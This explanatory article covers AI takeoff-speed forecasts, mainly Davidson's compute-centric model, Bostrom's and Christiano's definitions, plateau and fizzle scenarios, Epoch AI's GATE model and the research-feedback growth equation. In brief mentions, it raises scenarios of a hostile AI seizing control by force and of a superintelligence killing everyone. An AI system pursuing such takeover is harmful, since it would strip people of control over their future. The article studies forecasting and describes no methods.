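# Slow takeoff and fizzle scenarios for AI: compute-centric models, plateaus and uneven progress

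## What are a slow takeoff, a plateau and a fizzle?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it. A slow takeoff lasts many years, though authors differ widely on how many. The length matters because it limits what people can do once the change is under way. In his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson writes that a faster takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. It also gives safety researchers less time with systems that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do great harm, and makes it more likely that one developer will get far ahead of the rest.

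A plateau is a period when AI ability stops rising or rises much more slowly than before. A fizzle is a feedback loop in which AI helps improve AI, but each round of improvement adds proportionally less than the last, so growth fades.

### Compute and ability

Many models of takeoff start from computing power. An AI model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used to train it. Better methods reduce the training compute required to reach a given level of ability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of this required compute, so halving the requirement doubles efficiency. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

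Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and, three years later, trains its successor with 10²⁵ FLOP. Meanwhile, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for any given ability to a quarter. Physical compute has grown tenfold and efficiency fourfold, so effective compute has grown fortyfold. Matching the second model with the old algorithms would have taken 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Real gains in efficiency have been large. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, doubling about every nine months, by one simple measure: the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. They caution that a fuller account would also consider what models can do with their training and whether the gains depend on the size of the training run.

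Effective compute describes the inputs to a model, and researchers often use one of two measures for the resulting capabilities. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Elasticity, a more general term from economics, is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, 1% more input yields 0.5% more output.

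### Where the clock starts and stops

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) defines takeoff as beginning when a machine matches the general intellectual ability of a representative adult with access to a developed country's information and tools. It ends at strong superintelligence, a level far above humanity's combined intellect. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In a slow takeoff that lasts decades, Bostrom writes, people could train new experts, try one approach after another and negotiate treaties. In a moderate one, they could use existing institutions to address the problem but would have little time to build new ones. In a fast one, they could rely only on preparations they had already made.

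Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable. He treats a system's rate of improvement as the design effort put into it divided by its resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance. He expected effort to grow once a machine reached human level, and he saw several ways for recalcitrance to fall. For example, a human-level machine that knew little could learn quickly by reading, absorbing the Library of Congress within weeks. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, asked why such a fast reader would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Developers have since trained language models on text at that scale, long before any model matched people across the board, so most of this potential speedup has already been used.

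Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines a slow takeoff by economic growth instead. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as one where the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% recently, so even a slow takeoff would be a drastic change. Christiano argues that a cruder version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, and that a cruder version of human-level AI would have almost as big an impact. Weaker systems would therefore transform the world before the strongest ones arrived. His definition depends on the order of the doublings and puts little limit on how quickly one follows the other. If world output doubled over four years and again in the fifth, the takeoff would still count as slow.

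Davidson restates the test as a ratio between successive doubling times, with 4 or more as fast and 2 or less as slow. In his table of these ratios for world output since 5000 BC, none exceeds 2.7, although he mentions a plausible ratio above 4 around the agricultural revolution, where the table begins. A fast takeoff in this sense would have almost no precedent in economic history. That is only a weak reason to be cautious about expecting one, since nobody has introduced machines that think into an economy before.

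For his own forecasts, Davidson mostly uses a different measure, the number of years between when AI could readily automate a fifth of all cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. His middle estimate is about three years. Cognitive tasks include whatever a person could do remotely and the mental part of physical work, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that the engineering and workflow changes would be profitable, that an organisation could complete them within a year if it made them a priority, and that there is enough computing power to run as many copies as it would take to replace the workers. Davidson concedes that nobody can currently measure most of these quantities in a straightforward way.

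An invented example shows how much the three definitions can differ. AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in year 0 and all of them in year 12. Companies and regulators keep nearly all of this AI out of use, and world output keeps growing by 3% a year. The first machine with the general ability of a typical adult appears at the end of year 12, and strong superintelligence follows eleven months later. Companies and regulators then let AI into wide use, and world output doubles within a year.

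| Author | What the author measures | The invented future |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Time from human-level AI to strong superintelligence | Eleven months: moderate |
| Christiano | Whether a four-year doubling of world output precedes a one-year doubling | No such doubling came first: fast |
| Davidson | Time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100% | Twelve years: slow |

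Two people who predict a "slow takeoff" may therefore expect very different things, since a five-year upheaval that Christiano would call slow falls in Bostrom's moderate band. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey, reports that some critics would rather measure takeoff by the work people must do to align the systems (make them pursue what their makers intend) than by clock time. The amount of alignment work may matter more than the time elapsed, but it is harder to measure.

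### Gradual change can still be fast

A takeoff can be fast without sudden jumps. The essayist Scott Alexander compares it to the face of Everest, which is steep even though no spot is much higher than the spot beside it. If one level of ability takes a thousand times the effective compute of another, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers get from the lower level to the higher in three years. If it grows a hundredfold a year, they need eighteen months. Progress is continuous in both cases. In his summary post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson gives about a 15% chance to a takeoff of less than a year, even assuming that progress is continuous.

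A takeoff could also be long and discontinuous, if ability stood still for a decade and then leapt when somebody found a new method. Whether progress looks discontinuous depends partly on the time scale of the graph. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that world output over 10,000 years fits a single hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate itself keeps rising, yet the industrial revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia. The essay describes trends of this kind as "continuous, but fast".

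Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a fast takeoff, doubts that continuity in the technology tells us much about its effects. In his exchange with Christiano, *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), he gives the example of the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction. He grants that there was an almost critical pile about an hour earlier. He mainly expects world output to stay on trend until a superintelligence kills everyone, with no four-year doubling beforehand.

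The disagreement is about how useful an almost-finished system would be. Christiano considers the step from chimpanzees to humans the best argument against his view, since an AI at the chimpanzee's level would have little use. But he thinks the analogy is weak because evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas developers will select their systems for usefulness at every stage. Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but far less than 10% of the human impact, so a small addition to a design can open up many domains at once. Both arguments rely on a single case, which is too little evidence for a confident forecast either way.

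The term "slow takeoff" has added to the confusion. Christiano describes a slow takeoff as one in which AI has a larger impact sooner, because weaker systems already matter. Yudkowsky calls that phrasing disingenuous because the date when superintelligence comes within reach is part of the dispute. One forum post is titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, and the replacements discussed there include "soft" and "hard", "steep" and "shallow", and "hare" and "tortoise".

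### Ability and economic effect

Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, the growth in what AI can do, from impact takeoff, the growth in its effects on the world. Capabilities could grow quickly while regulation, safety concerns and other obstacles to adoption take decades to clear. Impact could also grow faster than capabilities, if firms adopt each generation of AI more quickly than the last or if regulators hold AI back until a hostile system takes control from people by force. For AI that does what people intend, his summary post suggests that capabilities takeoff would take about three years and actual use across the economy about ten.

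Physical limits widen the gap between AI's abilities and its economic effects. In Davidson's growth model, an infinite supply of cognitive labour would raise world output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of machines and buildings stayed the same, because thinking cannot replace physical inputs such as the materials in a house. He also warns that economic signs may appear long after dangerous abilities do, so steady growth figures are poor evidence that a takeoff has not begun. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction within AI research, where a laboratory may keep employing its researchers even when it has systems that could match them at equal cost.

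### Four slower paths

In a long steady climb, AI's abilities keep improving at roughly their present pace but have a long way to go. Davidson takes this path seriously because machines may suit some tasks far better than others. People may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked on farms, using methods that come nowhere near automating the rest. AI could similarly automate a fifth of today's tasks and still be far from automating the rest.

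A plateau may come from a shortage of inputs. Davidson notes that much recent progress came from putting a growing fraction of the world's chips into AI training, which cannot continue forever. Cunningham and colleagues add that high-quality data, electrical power and capital could also run short. In this kind of plateau, the methods still work, and more of the missing input would restart progress.

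The methods may also reach a ceiling, where developers have chips and data to spare but more effective compute adds very little ability. Cunningham and colleagues describe this case in terms of elasticity, with researchers finding better algorithms at an increasing rate while the effect of those algorithms on ability shrinks towards zero. Buying more chips would not help much, but a new method might. The two kinds of plateau would look alike on a chart of ECI scores, and an observer could tell them apart only by knowing what inputs developers had used.

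In a fizzle, AI speeds up research on algorithms, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further, but the percentage gains shrink over time. Suppose algorithmic efficiency, measured at equal intervals with the number of researchers and chips held constant, goes 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. The absolute gains grow, but the percentage gains fall from 300% to 125%, then to 78% and 56%. This happens when a 1% rise in efficiency increases the output of further improvements by less than 1%. The opposite outcome is an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates so much that years of progress happen in months or less.

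AI ability can keep rising quickly even as the loop fades, as long as people keep adding researchers and chips from outside the loop. But progress then depends on those additions, so a shortage slows it more than it would if the loop could sustain itself. The loop's strength can also change over time, so a period of acceleration may end in a fizzle when a scarce input starts to limit research.

The word "fizzle" first had a broader meaning in this debate. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak (2023), describes five possible futures, called AI-Fizzle, Futurama, AI-Dystopia, Singularia and Paperclipalypse, without assigning probabilities to them. LessWrong's *AI Fizzle* applies the term to futures in which nobody ever creates transformative AI and the technology's overall effect is smaller than that of the industrial revolution or the computer. Economists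 who model AI research now use the word only for the loop. Cunningham and colleagues use "fizzling out" for growth whose rate falls as the technology improves, whatever level the technology has reached. Davidson similarly wrote in 2023 that the loop might fizzle out only after a laboratory had built superhuman AI, an outcome that Aaronson and Barak's AI-Fizzle excludes.

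## How does the compute-centric model estimate the length of a takeoff?

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates the length of a takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute that developers need to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily do all of them. The speed is the rate at which effective compute in the largest training run grows. Davidson's median estimate is 2.9 years. He first reaches intermediate estimates of 8, 12 and 5 years, and the changes between them show how much each assumption matters.

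### From Bio Anchors to the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson built on Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy. He uses it to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that could readily perform essentially every cognitive task as well as a human professional. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes Bio Anchors as a model with three factors. The first is a probability distribution over the compute needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. Cotra based her candidate amounts on biology, such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and left some probability that no amount would be enough. The second factor is how fast better algorithms lower this requirement, and the third is how fast the largest training run grows as chips get cheaper and budgets get bigger. AGI becomes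 possible once the largest training run uses as much compute as AGI then requires.

For example, Davidson's own median requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If better algorithms later cut that a thousandfold, a training run of 10³³ FLOP would be enough.

Bio Anchors estimates when AGI will arrive, but not how long the approach to it will last. Its trends in required and available compute are steady exponentials, and AI has no effect on either before they meet. In his Full Takeoff Model, a simulation, Davidson instead makes progress in algorithms and chips depend on research spending, with each further gain costing more than the last. Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model. He also lets AI that falls short of AGI do part of the research and part of the work in the wider economy. This requires a second threshold besides the one for AGI, which is the effective compute needed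 to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. The ratio between the two thresholds is called the effective FLOP gap.

Both changes bring AGI closer. With the same distribution of training requirements as Bio Anchors, the Full Takeoff Model puts the median date for full automation at 2043, ten years earlier than Bio Anchors does. Davidson attributes about six years of the shift to help from weaker AI and about two to faster growth in spending on training.

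### How large is the gap?

Davidson's best guess is that AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could do 20% of tasks, but he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks lies somewhere between the AI of 2023 and AGI, so the compute gap between it and AGI must be smaller than the gap between 2023's AI and AGI. The largest training run Davidson considered used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 11.5 orders of magnitude short of the 10³⁶ FLOP training requirement for AGI, which sets an upper limit. (The figure in his summary is 7.5, which must be a slip, because he then lowers the limit to 9.) He gets to 9 by judging that a model trained with 300 times more effective compute than the best of 2023, or about 10²⁷ FLOP, still could not readily do 20% of cognitive tasks.

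Progress in language models suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with roughly 300 times the compute of GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size, a 90,000-fold increase in compute, might separate AI that can perform 20% of tasks from AI that can perform all of them. He also notes that, on extrapolated trends, language models will solve some benchmarks with four orders of magnitude less compute than others. Tasks across the economy vary more than benchmarks do, so on this evidence he expects the real gap to exceed four orders of magnitude.

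Comparisons between brains suggest a smaller gap. Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about 5 extra IQ points. Compounded, that gives about 120 extra points for a brain ten times larger, which Davidson thinks would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute, because developers also train larger models on more data, so this suggests a gap of two orders of magnitude. If the comparison is with the learning a brain does over a lifetime, the gap is one order of magnitude. Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives a similar estimate. Human brains have about three times as many synapses, and a model three times larger would need about ten times the compute.

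Automating only part of a job is difficult in practice, which also narrows the gap. The tasks in a job depend on one another, and firms have organised the work around one person who knows the whole context. To do a fifth of the tasks without years of reorganisation, AI may need to be nearly good enough to do the entire job.

A final argument for a wider gap is that tasks may differ in how long a model has to think about each item of training data. Bio Anchors calls this the horizon length, which is different from a model's time horizon. Training with ten seconds of thought per item might be enough for 20% of tasks, while the rest might require a month per item. A month is about 260,000 times as long as ten seconds, so this difference alone would make the gap more than five orders of magnitude.

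Davidson settles on four because a gap below two would conflict with how AI has improved with compute, and a gap much above five would conflict with the brain data. Neither constraint is firm. The first relies on an impression of how much better GPT-3 was than GPT-2, and the second extrapolates a weak correlation among people far beyond any existing brain. The brain argument also treats intelligence as a single scale, so it ignores the uneven strengths of machines, which are Davidson's main reason for taking a wide gap seriously.

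### How fast would developers cross it?

Three quantities multiply to give the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The speed is the sum of the growth rates of software (algorithmic efficiency), FLOP per dollar and spending, because growth rates add when quantities multiply. Davidson further splits spending into the world's total spending on compute and the fraction of the world's compute that goes into the largest training run.

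He expects all of these to grow faster after a moment he calls "wake up", when investors and governments grasp what AI is worth. In the model this happens once AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. The table gives his estimates for the years just afterwards, not counting any help from AI.

| Component | Growth after wake-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 31% a year, doubling in 2.2 years | Research spending grows 25% a year, and each doubling of the total spent so far yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency |
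| FLOP per dollar | Doubles in about 3 years at first, then faster | Each doubling of total hardware research spending yields about 5 doublings |
| World spending on compute | 22% a year, doubling in about 3 years | Past growth of chip revenue, time to build a factory, wartime munitions |
| Fraction of world compute in the largest run | 72% a year, until it reaches a cap | Davidson's guess |

The hardware row doesn't show the delay between faster spending growth and faster hardware gains. Davidson expects annual spending on hardware research to grow by 17% a year after wake-up, up from about 5%. But the gains depend on cumulative spending, and its growth rate takes about eight years to pass 10%.

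The last row contains an inconsistency. Davidson writes that the fraction will grow "~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)", but his rates are instantaneous, so a rate of g multiplies a quantity by eᵍ in a year. A rate of 72% therefore slightly more than doubles the fraction each year, and tripling it would take a rate of 110%. The rest of his arithmetic follows the lower figure, since he allows three years for the fraction to rise tenfold, which would take about two years if it tripled annually. The error barely affects his main estimate, because the fraction reaches its cap well before the end of the takeoff in either case.

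Effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the fraction is rising, and by about 0.4 afterwards. If the rising fraction covers one of the four orders of magnitude, the other components take about eight years to cover the remaining three at 0.4 a year. With a gap of only two orders of magnitude, the same calculation gives two to three years. Developers can cross a short gap mostly by taking a larger share of existing chips.

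### What does automation add?

The eight-year estimate assumes that people keep building better AI but never put it to work. To account for the work AI would do, Davidson adapts a model from the economics of automation in which output depends on many tasks, none of which can fully replace another.

Suppose people spread their labour evenly over all tasks, and AI then takes over a share x of them. The workers move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets 1/(1−x) times as much labour as before. If AI produces as much on each of its tasks as people now do on each of theirs, the output of every task rises by that factor, and so does total output. This is the smallest effect automation can have in the model.

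Automation has its largest effect when AI supplies the automated tasks in unlimited amounts. The tasks people still do then limit total output, and a parameter ρ (rho) determines how tightly. If y is the output of one task, total output is the average of y^ρ over all tasks, raised to the power 1/ρ. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5. When ρ is negative, a task with unlimited output adds nothing to the average, so only the remaining share of tasks, 1−x, counts. Each of those tasks has an output of 1/(1−x), so total output is 1/(1−x) raised to the power 1 + 1/(−ρ). At ρ = −0.5, this is the cube of 1/(1−x).

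| Share of tasks automated | Smallest multiple of output | Largest multiple of output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

A ρ of −0.5 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of two thirds. This elasticity measures how well one input can replace another, and when it is below 1, the scarce input limits total output.

The same formula applies to research, with research done per year in place of economic output. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that by the time AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy, it will have automated 20% to 40% of the tasks in AI research and sped that research up by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. Both speedups are near the lower end of what the formula allows. They are immediate boosts. Whether they last depends on the returns to research effort, because faster research also uses up the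 easier ideas sooner.

The Full Takeoff Model also includes physical limits by assigning machines and equipment a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can do. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no new equipment would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. He estimates that it would increase world output about sixfold in his summary, but fourfold in his full report. In software research, the chips that run experiments play the role of equipment.

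The simulation then moves forward in small steps. At each step it calculates the effective compute used in the largest training run and converts that into the share of tasks AI can perform. With the best-guess settings, 10³² FLOP corresponds to 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ to 100%, and the model interpolates between them. The share of tasks determines how much research gets done, and that research improves software and chips. The economy also grows, spending on training grows with it, and the next step starts from the updated values.

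A shortage of chips to run the AI rarely limits automation in these simulations. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates that renting the computing power of a human brain would cost about $10 an hour at the prices of the time. On his best-guess settings, the world could run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time the first one was trained.

### From eight years to three

Each refinement of the model changes the estimate.

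| Version of the model | What it adds | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | Human investment only | About 8 years |
| Full Takeoff Model without automation | Further bottlenecks and delays in research and investment | About 12 years |
| Full Takeoff Model | AI does a growing share of research and other work | About 5 years |
| Monte Carlo, first effect | Median gap falls from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude | About 4 years |
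| Monte Carlo, second effect | AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy | About 3 years |

Automation therefore shortens the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, the largest change in the table. The last two rows come from a Monte Carlo analysis, in which Davidson ran the simulation 10,000 times, drawing inputs at random between a conservative and an aggressive value. He discarded combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This lowered the median gap, because a low requirement for AGI combined with a wide gap would have put AI that can do 20% of tasks within reach already.

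The next table compares the results with those of a second run, which used a much lower median training requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP, and with Davidson's personal estimates. A tenth of the cases are shorter than the figure in the 10% row, and a tenth are longer than the figure in the 90% row.

| Percentile | Monte Carlo (years) | Monte Carlo with lower training requirements (years) | Davidson's own view (years) |
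|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

Davidson gives the 90th percentile of the main run as 11 years in the text but 12.5 in both tables, so 12.5 is the safer figure to use.

His own range of takeoff lengths is wider than the model's at both ends. He adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI ability might jump in a way the model cannot represent. He lengthens the other estimates by about 30% to allow for the time it takes to gather data, put AI to use and move people into new work. He does not allow for people deliberately slowing down because they fear a catastrophe.

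The Monte Carlo column also leaves out some of the slowest futures. It excludes the runs in which AI could not automate everything by 2100, which make up between a tenth and a fifth of the total. Those runs tend to have the highest training requirements, which also lengthen takeoff, so the full set would probably have a longer tail of slow takeoffs than the table shows.

Most of the acceleration comes late. The median doubling time for software is 2.9 years a decade before full automation and still 2.4 years five years before. It falls to 1.2 years two years before full automation and to about ten weeks one year before. Halfway through a ten-year takeoff, an observer could see research moving at close to its usual pace and have little sign that it would speed up so much in the last two years.

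### What would make it last more than ten years?

Davidson found it hard to get the model to predict a takeoff longer than ten years without assuming that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take at least 10³⁸ FLOP. That is a hundred times his median and matches the conservative long-horizon estimate in Bio Anchors. He expects effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff, or about ten-million-fold over ten years. A ten-year takeoff therefore needs a gap of around seven orders of magnitude between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI. He also thinks AI that can do 20% of tasks is far beyond the AI of 2023, so adding a gap that large would put AGI very far away.

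People who expect a takeoff lasting decades usually believe that AI short of AGI will be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year and that AGI is not extraordinarily hard to train. Davidson thinks these beliefs are hard to reconcile with such a slow takeoff, because AI worth that much would attract enormous investment and speed up research, and the largest training run would soon reach any moderate compute requirement for AGI.

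When Davidson varied one input at a time, the training requirement affected the length of takeoff most, followed by the gap. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer named the gap as the most important input. The two are hard to separate, since a low requirement leaves no room for a wide gap. Davidson ranks the penalty for running research in parallel (doubling the researchers less than doubles progress) and the returns to software research next. He then lists how much easier AI research is to automate than other work and how tightly the unautomated tasks hold research back. The last input is how far developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting the model think longer. He cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 answers to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as using a model 30 times larger.

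Davidson also finds that slower takeoffs bring AGI sooner if its difficulty stays the same. Shortening the takeoff by two years delays full automation by three, because useful AI arrives later and so helps less with the research. This holds in the model, where he can widen the gap without changing anything else, but in reality one obstacle might affect several inputs at once. If the harder tasks need data that nobody has collected, the takeoff lengthens, but AI may also become less useful in research and investors may lose interest, so AGI would arrive later too.

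The ten-year rule has a similar weakness. Suppose AI automates the easiest fifth of tasks, there is too little data to automate the rest, and investment largely stops for a decade. Takeoff would then be long even if AGI required only modest compute. The model cannot produce this scenario because it does not include data as an input and it assumes that spending always rises after wake-up. The lack of long takeoffs with moderate training requirements in its results is therefore weak evidence that they will not happen.

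The interpolation between thresholds also ties the requirements for easy tasks to the requirement for AGI. The code places the requirements for 10% and 5% of tasks below the 20% threshold, and it places them further below when the gap between that threshold and AGI is wider. Suppose a user raises the requirement for AGI from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and holds the 20% threshold at 10³². The requirement for 5% of tasks then falls by a factor of about twelve, though the user has changed nothing about easy tasks. Wake-up arrives about two and a half years earlier, and the takeoff lasts 8.6 years. If the requirements for easy tasks stay where they were, the same inputs produce a takeoff of 11 years, a modest difference that crosses the ten-year line.

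### What the model leaves out

Davidson's most basic assumption is that researchers in 2020 could have trained AGI if they had been given a vast amount of compute and two to five years to experiment with it. The model therefore treats every later discovery as a reduction in the compute required. If AGI depends on an idea that no amount of compute could replace, the distance in the model is meaningless, and the timing of the takeoff depends on when someone finds that idea.

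Davidson lists data and training environments among the inputs missing from his model. He thinks omitting them could bias the estimate in either direction, depending on how quickly developers can produce more, but he notes that the supply of good data was not doubling every one to three years, as the model's inputs were. The model also assumes that organisations deploy AI as soon as it is profitable and that workers move immediately to tasks AI cannot do. Delays in either would slow progress, although Davidson expects them to be short inside AI laboratories, which don't have to persuade customers or regulators before using their own systems for research.

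The endpoints are also a problem, because firms can profitably hand a task to AI that does it less well than the people it replaces. For example, an employee might cost $60,000 a year and bring in $90,000, while a program costs $5,000 and brings in $70,000. The firm makes more profit by switching, although its output falls. If many early cases are like this, AI reaches the 20% mark while its work is still well short of human quality, and the remaining distance is longer than the model assumes. The list of tasks also dates from 2020, so when AI can perform all of them, people may still have plenty of new kinds of work to do.

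Evidence from outside the model makes any forecast of less than ten years across most of the economy seem too short. In chess, Go and draughts, AI took decades to get from the level of weak human players to that of the best. Davidson offers several replies to this objection. Much of that progress came before machine learning and with little funding, and no AI was helping with the research. The relevant range of ability may also be narrower than in games, because it includes only people good enough to earn a living at a task, not beginners. He calls the topic very important and does not claim to have settled it.

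Critics have also argued that the model's dates for AGI are too early. They point out that the internet is filling with AI-generated text, which may make it worse as training data, and that publishers are restricting much of the rest. A war over Taiwan could halt production of the most advanced chips for a year or two. Workers who lose their jobs to AI do not always find equally productive ones, so automation may raise world output, and therefore spending on AI, by less than the formula implies. These arguments mostly concern the date. For example, a chip shortage in the years before AI can do 20% of tasks would postpone the takeoff without making it longer.

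The case for a long delay also rested on the claim that models like those of 2020 lack the abstract reasoning that many jobs demand. In 2023 the best program solved 31% of the hidden puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test of reasoning from a few examples on which people average 84%. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5% on the first version of the benchmark. Solving these puzzles does not show that a model can do those jobs, but the earlier failure on them no longer supports a long delay.

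The penalty for parallel research affects both the date and the length of takeoff. Davidson sets the exponent at 0.7, so doubling research effort multiplies progress by 1.6. With an exponent of 0.1, the multiple is 1.07, and full automation moves from 2040 to 2045 on his best-guess settings. Davidson has since acknowledged that 0.7 may be too optimistic, but he gives reasons for not going as low as 0.1. Part of the measured penalty reflects rising salaries and weaker recruits as a field grows, and neither applies to copies of an AI. A severe penalty would also make it more valuable to run fewer copies at higher speed, which isn't possible with human researchers.

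He has conceded more on economic growth, agreeing that his GDP assumptions were aggressive and unrealistic. He doubts that this changes the results much, since AI spending depends more on the fraction of GDP that people are willing to invest than on the size of GDP. The concession would matter more if investors wait for economic results before committing, because wake-up would then come later.

### How do the 2023 inputs look in 2026?

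The rate of software progress that Davidson assumed now looks slow. Most measurements available to him put the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency at one to two years, but he assumed 2.5 years for the algorithms that would train AGI, which he called conservative. At that pace, efficiency grows about sevenfold in seven years, whereas Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it grew 700-fold from 2019 to 2026.

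Replacing Davidson's 2.2-year doubling time with their nine months in the simple calculation shortens the takeoff from about eight years to about five, not counting any help from AI. This estimate is rough at best, because their figure covers only text prediction, and progress towards AI that can do every cognitive task may be slower. Davidson himself used a faster rate, with software already doubling about once a year, when he argued that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year.

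Even with faster software progress, the length of the takeoff is still uncertain, because the distance in effective compute is as uncertain as it was in 2023. Nobody has yet observed AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and measured how much effective compute it took. A new Monte Carlo run would also need an updated filter. Davidson discarded any combination of inputs in which the AI of 2023 could automate more than 1% of the economy, and the threshold for 2026 should probably be higher.

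### What does GATE change?

Davidson describes his treatment of investment as "hacky". Spending follows one path before wake-up and a faster one afterwards, whatever return investors expect. Epoch AI, whose staff had programmed the Full Takeoff Model for him, later built the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or *GATE* (2025), which combines a compute-based account of AI development with a framework for automation and a model of economic growth. Investment in the growth model is endogenous, meaning it follows from conditions inside the model. The growth model also includes adjustment costs, which make expanding quickly more expensive than expanding slowly.

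Epoch AI's documentation describes the core of the model as an automation feedback loop, in which investment pays for the compute to train and run more capable AI. The model therefore doesn't need a fixed wake-up point, because heavy spending can begin while AI still automates very little if the expected gains are large enough. In its announcement, Epoch AI reports that the model's results suggest large investments in AI followed by economic growth. Adjustment costs slow investment by making it expensive to build everything at once.

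The greater detail makes the model harder to check. One of its developers at Epoch AI says it has more than forty parameters. In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub calls its assumptions about adjustment costs and the cost of various AI models controversial. He asks for a clearer account of how the cost of running an AI model rises with its size. He still values the work because it gives people something definite to argue about.

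GATE's default scenario now looks too fast. According to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, it has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. Growth has recently been about 3% a year, so as of October 2026 it would have to rise almost eightfold within months. Investment may respond to expected returns much as GATE assumes, but the default scenario turns that investment into output far faster than the economy has so far.

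## When does AI-assisted research accelerate, and when does it fade out?

In Davidson's simulations, putting AI to work shortened the takeoff from about twelve years to about five. Whether progress keeps accelerating once AI does all the research depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers. But each improvement uses up an idea, usually one of the easier ones, so the next takes more work. Economists compare the two effects with a number called the returns to research effort, or r. If r is above 1, progress speeds up even with a fixed number of people and chips. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady percentage rate, and if r is below 1, the rate falls.

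### The growth equation

The exponent λ (lambda) sets the penalty for parallel research, which arises when researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, there is no penalty, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the progress they make in a month. Davidson used 0.7.

Ideas also get harder to find over time, and the exponent β (beta) measures how quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage gain that a fixed team makes in a month, and if β is 0.5, the gain falls by about 30%.

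Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, combine the two exponents in an equation that economists also use for other technologies:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality, E is research labour, and dA/dt is how much A rises per unit of time. Dividing dA/dt by A gives the percentage growth rate, which equals E^λ divided by A^β. If E stays the same, this rate falls as A rises, so a fixed human workforce cannot keep software improving at a steady percentage rate.

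Full automation removes the need to hire people. If new software halves the computing needed to run an automated researcher, the same chips can run twice as many, so E doubles whenever A doubles. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

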